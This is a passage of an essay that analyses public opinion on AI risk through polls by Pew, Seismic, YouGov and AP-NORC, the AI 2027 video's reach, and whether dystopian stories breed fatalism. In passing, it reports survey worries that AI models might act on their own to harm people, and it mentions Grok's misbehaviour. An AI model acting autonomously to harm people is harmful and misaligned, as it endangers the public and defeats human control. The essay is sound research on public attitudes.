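Trippenbach and colleagues hope people who mobilise over jobs and children will win laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as compulsory safety tests and independent audits. They admit politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. The plan is more convincing for children than for jobs. A law requiring companies to test chatbots before release could both protect teenagers and catch systems with dangerous abilities. But an accountant whose firm replaces her with safe, well-tested AI has still lost her job, so she may campaign for something else.

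### How AI ranks among other issues

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. People can worry a great deal about AI when a pollster brings it up, yet not rank it highly. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other issues.

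A newer American survey also puts AI fairly low. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gave the percentage of registered voters who called each of 16 issues very important to their vote. These are some of them:

| Issue | All voters | Republican candidates' supporters | Democratic candidates' supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
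| The economy | 84 | 82 | 88 |
| Healthcare | 68 | 53 | 82 |
| Immigration | 59 | 72 | 53 |
| AI | 44 | 34 | 54 |
| Environment and climate policy | 41 | 15 | 66 |

AI ranked eleventh overall, ninth among supporters of Democratic candidates and twelfth among supporters of Republican candidates. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so they cannot show whether AI's importance rose. Pew let voters call any number of issues very important, so AI's 44% includes any voters who rated every issue that way.

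However, polls may count some concern about AI under other issues. A man who fears that AI will take his job may tell a pollster that his main issue is the economy. Trippenbach and colleagues think much of the public sees AI as one of a set of changes that make life more pressured and less stable.

Voters have much clearer views on data centres. Pew Research Center found that 61% disliked political leaders who supported building them nearby, and only 8% liked such leaders. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them.

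Efficacy may help explain the difference. A local council can refuse permission for a data centre, so a resident who objects knows whom to call and what to ask for. Someone worried about superintelligence has no similar local decision to influence. But opposition to data centres is poor evidence that dystopian stories mobilise people, since many opponents are worried about the environment and their own resources.

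### Nine million views

In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and focuses on risks from AI, made a video version of *AI 2027*, a long forecast with footnotes. The group expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December the video had 8.9 million views, about 1.4 million hours of viewing, and 363,000 likes.

That comes to a little over nine minutes per view, or 29% of the video's length. If nobody watched any part twice, at most 29% of views reached the end, because a larger share would have raised the average. The true share is probably much smaller, since many people must have left partway through. Most views therefore did not include the end of the story.

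The channel gained about 197,000 subscribers, or one for every 45 views, which is the only figure for what viewers did next. Subscribing takes one click and shows mainly that someone wants more videos. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it lacks good data on who is watching and whether the videos change anyone's behaviour. When a reader asked what the organisation was trying to achieve, a member of the team replied that measuring the effect was their biggest open question.

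The team also wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but wrote that "we aren't sure what" they should do. If Witte's model of fear is right, this lack of guidance matters more than the number of views, because frightened viewers who see nothing useful to do may avoid the subject.

The channel's second video, about the misbehaviour of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, got 2.7 million views, fewer than the *AI 2027* video. This seems to contradict the search data, in which real harms attracted more attention than warnings of extinction, although the *AI 2027* video had been out three months longer and viewers shared it more. 80,000 Hours thinks the story kept people watching *AI 2027*, but also credits the presenter, the cinematic look and repeated changes to the title and thumbnail. On average, people watched 35% of the Grok video, a larger share than for the *AI 2027* video.

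Some people who commented on the *AI 2027* video called it alarmist or too speculative, and others disliked how it set America against China. Yet 97% of the video's like-or-dislike ratings were likes. People who found the video too frightening may have closed it without commenting or rating it.

### A few readers in the right places

Defenders of these stories can reply that average opinion is the wrong thing to measure. If one view in 10,000 led somebody to change career, the *AI 2027* video would have produced about 890 new researchers and campaigners. They would be too few to show up in an opinion poll, but they could make a big difference to a small field.

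Trippenbach and colleagues offer some support for this, although they think warnings of extinction fail with the general public. Writing as members of the AI safety community, they recall that early warnings of mortal danger moved all of them to action. They consider themselves and their colleagues unusual, probably rightly, but a movement has to start with unusual people. Their experience does not show how often such warnings work, because anyone who heard them and gave up in despair probably does not work in AI safety and so is missing from the group.

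Officials are another small audience that might matter more than the public. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by Jason Barabas (2016) to argue that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues that the public ranks low. But they think the technology industry has more influence over officials than campaigners do, so campaigners need to make the public care enough to counter that influence, rather than focus only on officials.

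Vice-President J. D. Vance had read *AI 2027* by May 2025, and his case supports their pessimism about officials. More than a year later, President Trump was still resisting a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. Vance may have argued for caution in private. He may also have taken a different lesson from the intended one, since the story's Chinese company is only two months behind its American rival, which a reader could see as a reason to hurry. Like Reagan's viewing of *The Day After*, the case shows that a story reached someone powerful but not that it changed what he did.

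Some members of the public are already inclined to act. The Seismic Foundation divided its respondents into 20 groups by attitude, and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with two of them, which together represent about 51 million adults in the five countries. Members of one group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI eagerly, protest much more often than the average citizen, and are twice as likely as average to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

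In focus groups, the same people described AI as part of a wider loss of control over their lives. People who feel they have lost control can evidently still go on a protest, and the feeling may even be a reason to go.

### "Who is going to ask me?"

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked British people whether they felt able to influence how AI develops. The BBC commissioned the online survey, which 1,078 people completed, and 61.8% said they did not feel able to. These people then explained why in their own words.

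Many older respondents thought nobody would listen to them because of their age. About 30% said that nobody asked for or wanted their views. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Another 30% felt shut out because they lacked technical knowledge. Some thought companies were in charge, and others thought scientists or the government were, though one wrote that governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

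Few of these answers amount to fatalism. An 80-year-old woman who thinks politicians ignore people her age may still believe that a law would work if they passed one. Technological determinists came closest to fatalism. One wrote, "Advances in technology will continuously happen regardless if it's negative or positive". Cave and colleagues do not report how many people gave answers like this.

It is also unclear how much the 61.8% has to do with AI. One respondent asked how the average person influences the future at all. If the survey had asked the same question about house prices or foreign policy, most people might have said they felt just as powerless. They would have been mostly right, because one person seldom has much influence over any of these.

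Americans have since given similar answers about their own lives. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that in June 2025, 57% thought they had not too much or no control over the use of AI in their lives, and about 60% wanted more. Control over one's own use of AI is different from influence over its development, since a person may be able to delete every chatbot from their phone but have no way of influencing what OpenAI builds next.

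Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, suggested a practical reason why people feel powerless about AI in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. People chose to use the internet and smartphones, she said, but often do not know when they are dealing with AI. Wiblin added that someone whose employer replaces her with AI cannot opt out. People could feel powerless for these reasons even if they had never seen a film about robots.

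Surveys of young people mostly measure pessimism rather than fatalism. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 48% of Americans under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 60% of students worried that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future.

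Young voters' views on AI policy are weak evidence against resignation. In a December 2025 poll, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour developing AI carefully over developing it fast. But the pollsters did not ask whether voters expected careful development to happen.

### Doubts about government

Most Americans have little faith in the government to influence AI on their behalf. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten also lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In May 2026, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure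 AI is used appropriately* (2026).

People can think that a government will not do something without thinking that it cannot. The doubts also seem to depend on who is in office. Gottfried and colleagues report that Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, the reverse of what an earlier survey found. The most likely reason is that a Republican became president between the two surveys. A belief that technology develops regardless of what people do should not depend so much on who won the last election.

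Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to do it, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI. Someone ready to campaign for regulation therefore has no obvious place to start, and may do nothing for that reason alone.

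### Slower, but not stopped

Americans consistently ask for a different AI policy, which one would not expect if most of them were fatalists. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. They generally wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely. They thought companies and the government shared responsibility for managing AI, and more of them wanted the government to restrict it than to promote it.

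These answers suggest that people think restrictions could achieve something. A direct question would give stronger evidence, because people can want restrictions without believing they would work.

The same respondents also said that the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. The two wishes are compatible only if China also slows down, or if America's lead is large enough that it can give some up. A politician could therefore quote this poll for or against a slowdown. This might be one reason such a widespread opinion has had so little effect on policy, though the low ranking of AI as an election issue is a simpler explanation.

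Feeling powerless and wanting action must often go together. In the AP-NORC poll, reported by the Los Angeles Times, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Pew had found 15 months earlier that 57% felt little or no control over AI in their own lives. If both figures were true of the same population, at least 37% of adults would hold both views, because the shares add up to 137%. The gap between the polls makes this only a rough estimate. A person who holds both views doubts her own power but still expects the government to use its power, which is reasonable and not fatalistic.

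Three people who spoke to the Associated Press for its report on the poll combined these attitudes in different ways. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, said he could do nothing to control AI and that "It's going to evolve." Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in New Mexico, also expected AI to keep advancing by itself, but its speed did not bother her. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, thought politicians in Washington were doing nothing, but said that "we need to try to do something".

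Theusch may feel resigned for reasons other than the film, since one driver can hardly stop haulage companies from buying self-driving trucks. Opp sounded just as sure that AI would keep advancing, and the report does not mention a film in her case. Three interviews cannot show what causes such feelings in other people.

### Do stories cause the feeling of powerlessness?

Yam observed that a notable share of the people who described AI's risks to Pew in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She asked Wiblin how much of the concern about AI was "culturally primed", since she could not recall a feature film about a sinister smartphone. The mentions do not show how much, because people use films to talk about AI even when they do not believe them, as the Budapest interviews showed.

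Cave and colleagues have more direct evidence. They showed people eight short statements about AI's future, asked which ideas they had come across in the media or in conversation, and then asked whether they felt able to influence AI. The statements included the fears that computers would become more powerful than people (44% had heard of this) and that machines would replace people in jobs and relationships (55%). They found no relation between the ideas people had heard of and whether they felt able to influence AI. If such stories made people feel powerless, those who knew the frightening ones should have felt less able to influence it.

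This is evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule one out. Only 6% of respondents had heard of none of the eight ideas, so the survey could not reliably compare people who knew stories about AI with people who did not. Having heard of an idea is also a weak measure of exposure, because it groups someone who once saw a headline with someone who has watched *The Matrix* many times.

Other differences between people could have hidden an effect. Men and people with more education and income were more likely to have heard of machines becoming more powerful than humans. If these people also feel more influential in general, their confidence could have offset any discouragement from the stories. Cave and colleagues do not report adjusting for these differences.

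Experiments avoid the problem, but neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Battiston and colleagues reported whether their warnings about AI led people to think that no one could control the outcome. The closest results are about other subjects, and they conflict: people's sense of efficacy did not change after *The Hunger Games* but fell in one study of *The Day After*.

None of these studies establishes whether stories about AI make people feel powerless. Cave and colleagues suggest that future research test whether people feel more able to influence AI after a story that lets them imagine an active role for themselves. One group could read the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which a committee of ten decides everything, and another could read a version in which a public campaign changes the committee's vote. Researchers would then ask both groups how likely disaster is with and without a treaty, and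 whether they could do anything to help bring a treaty about. If the original ending makes people fatalistic, its readers should think a treaty would make less difference than the other group does. If it only makes them feel personally powerless, they should still think a treaty would help but doubt that they could do anything to get it signed.
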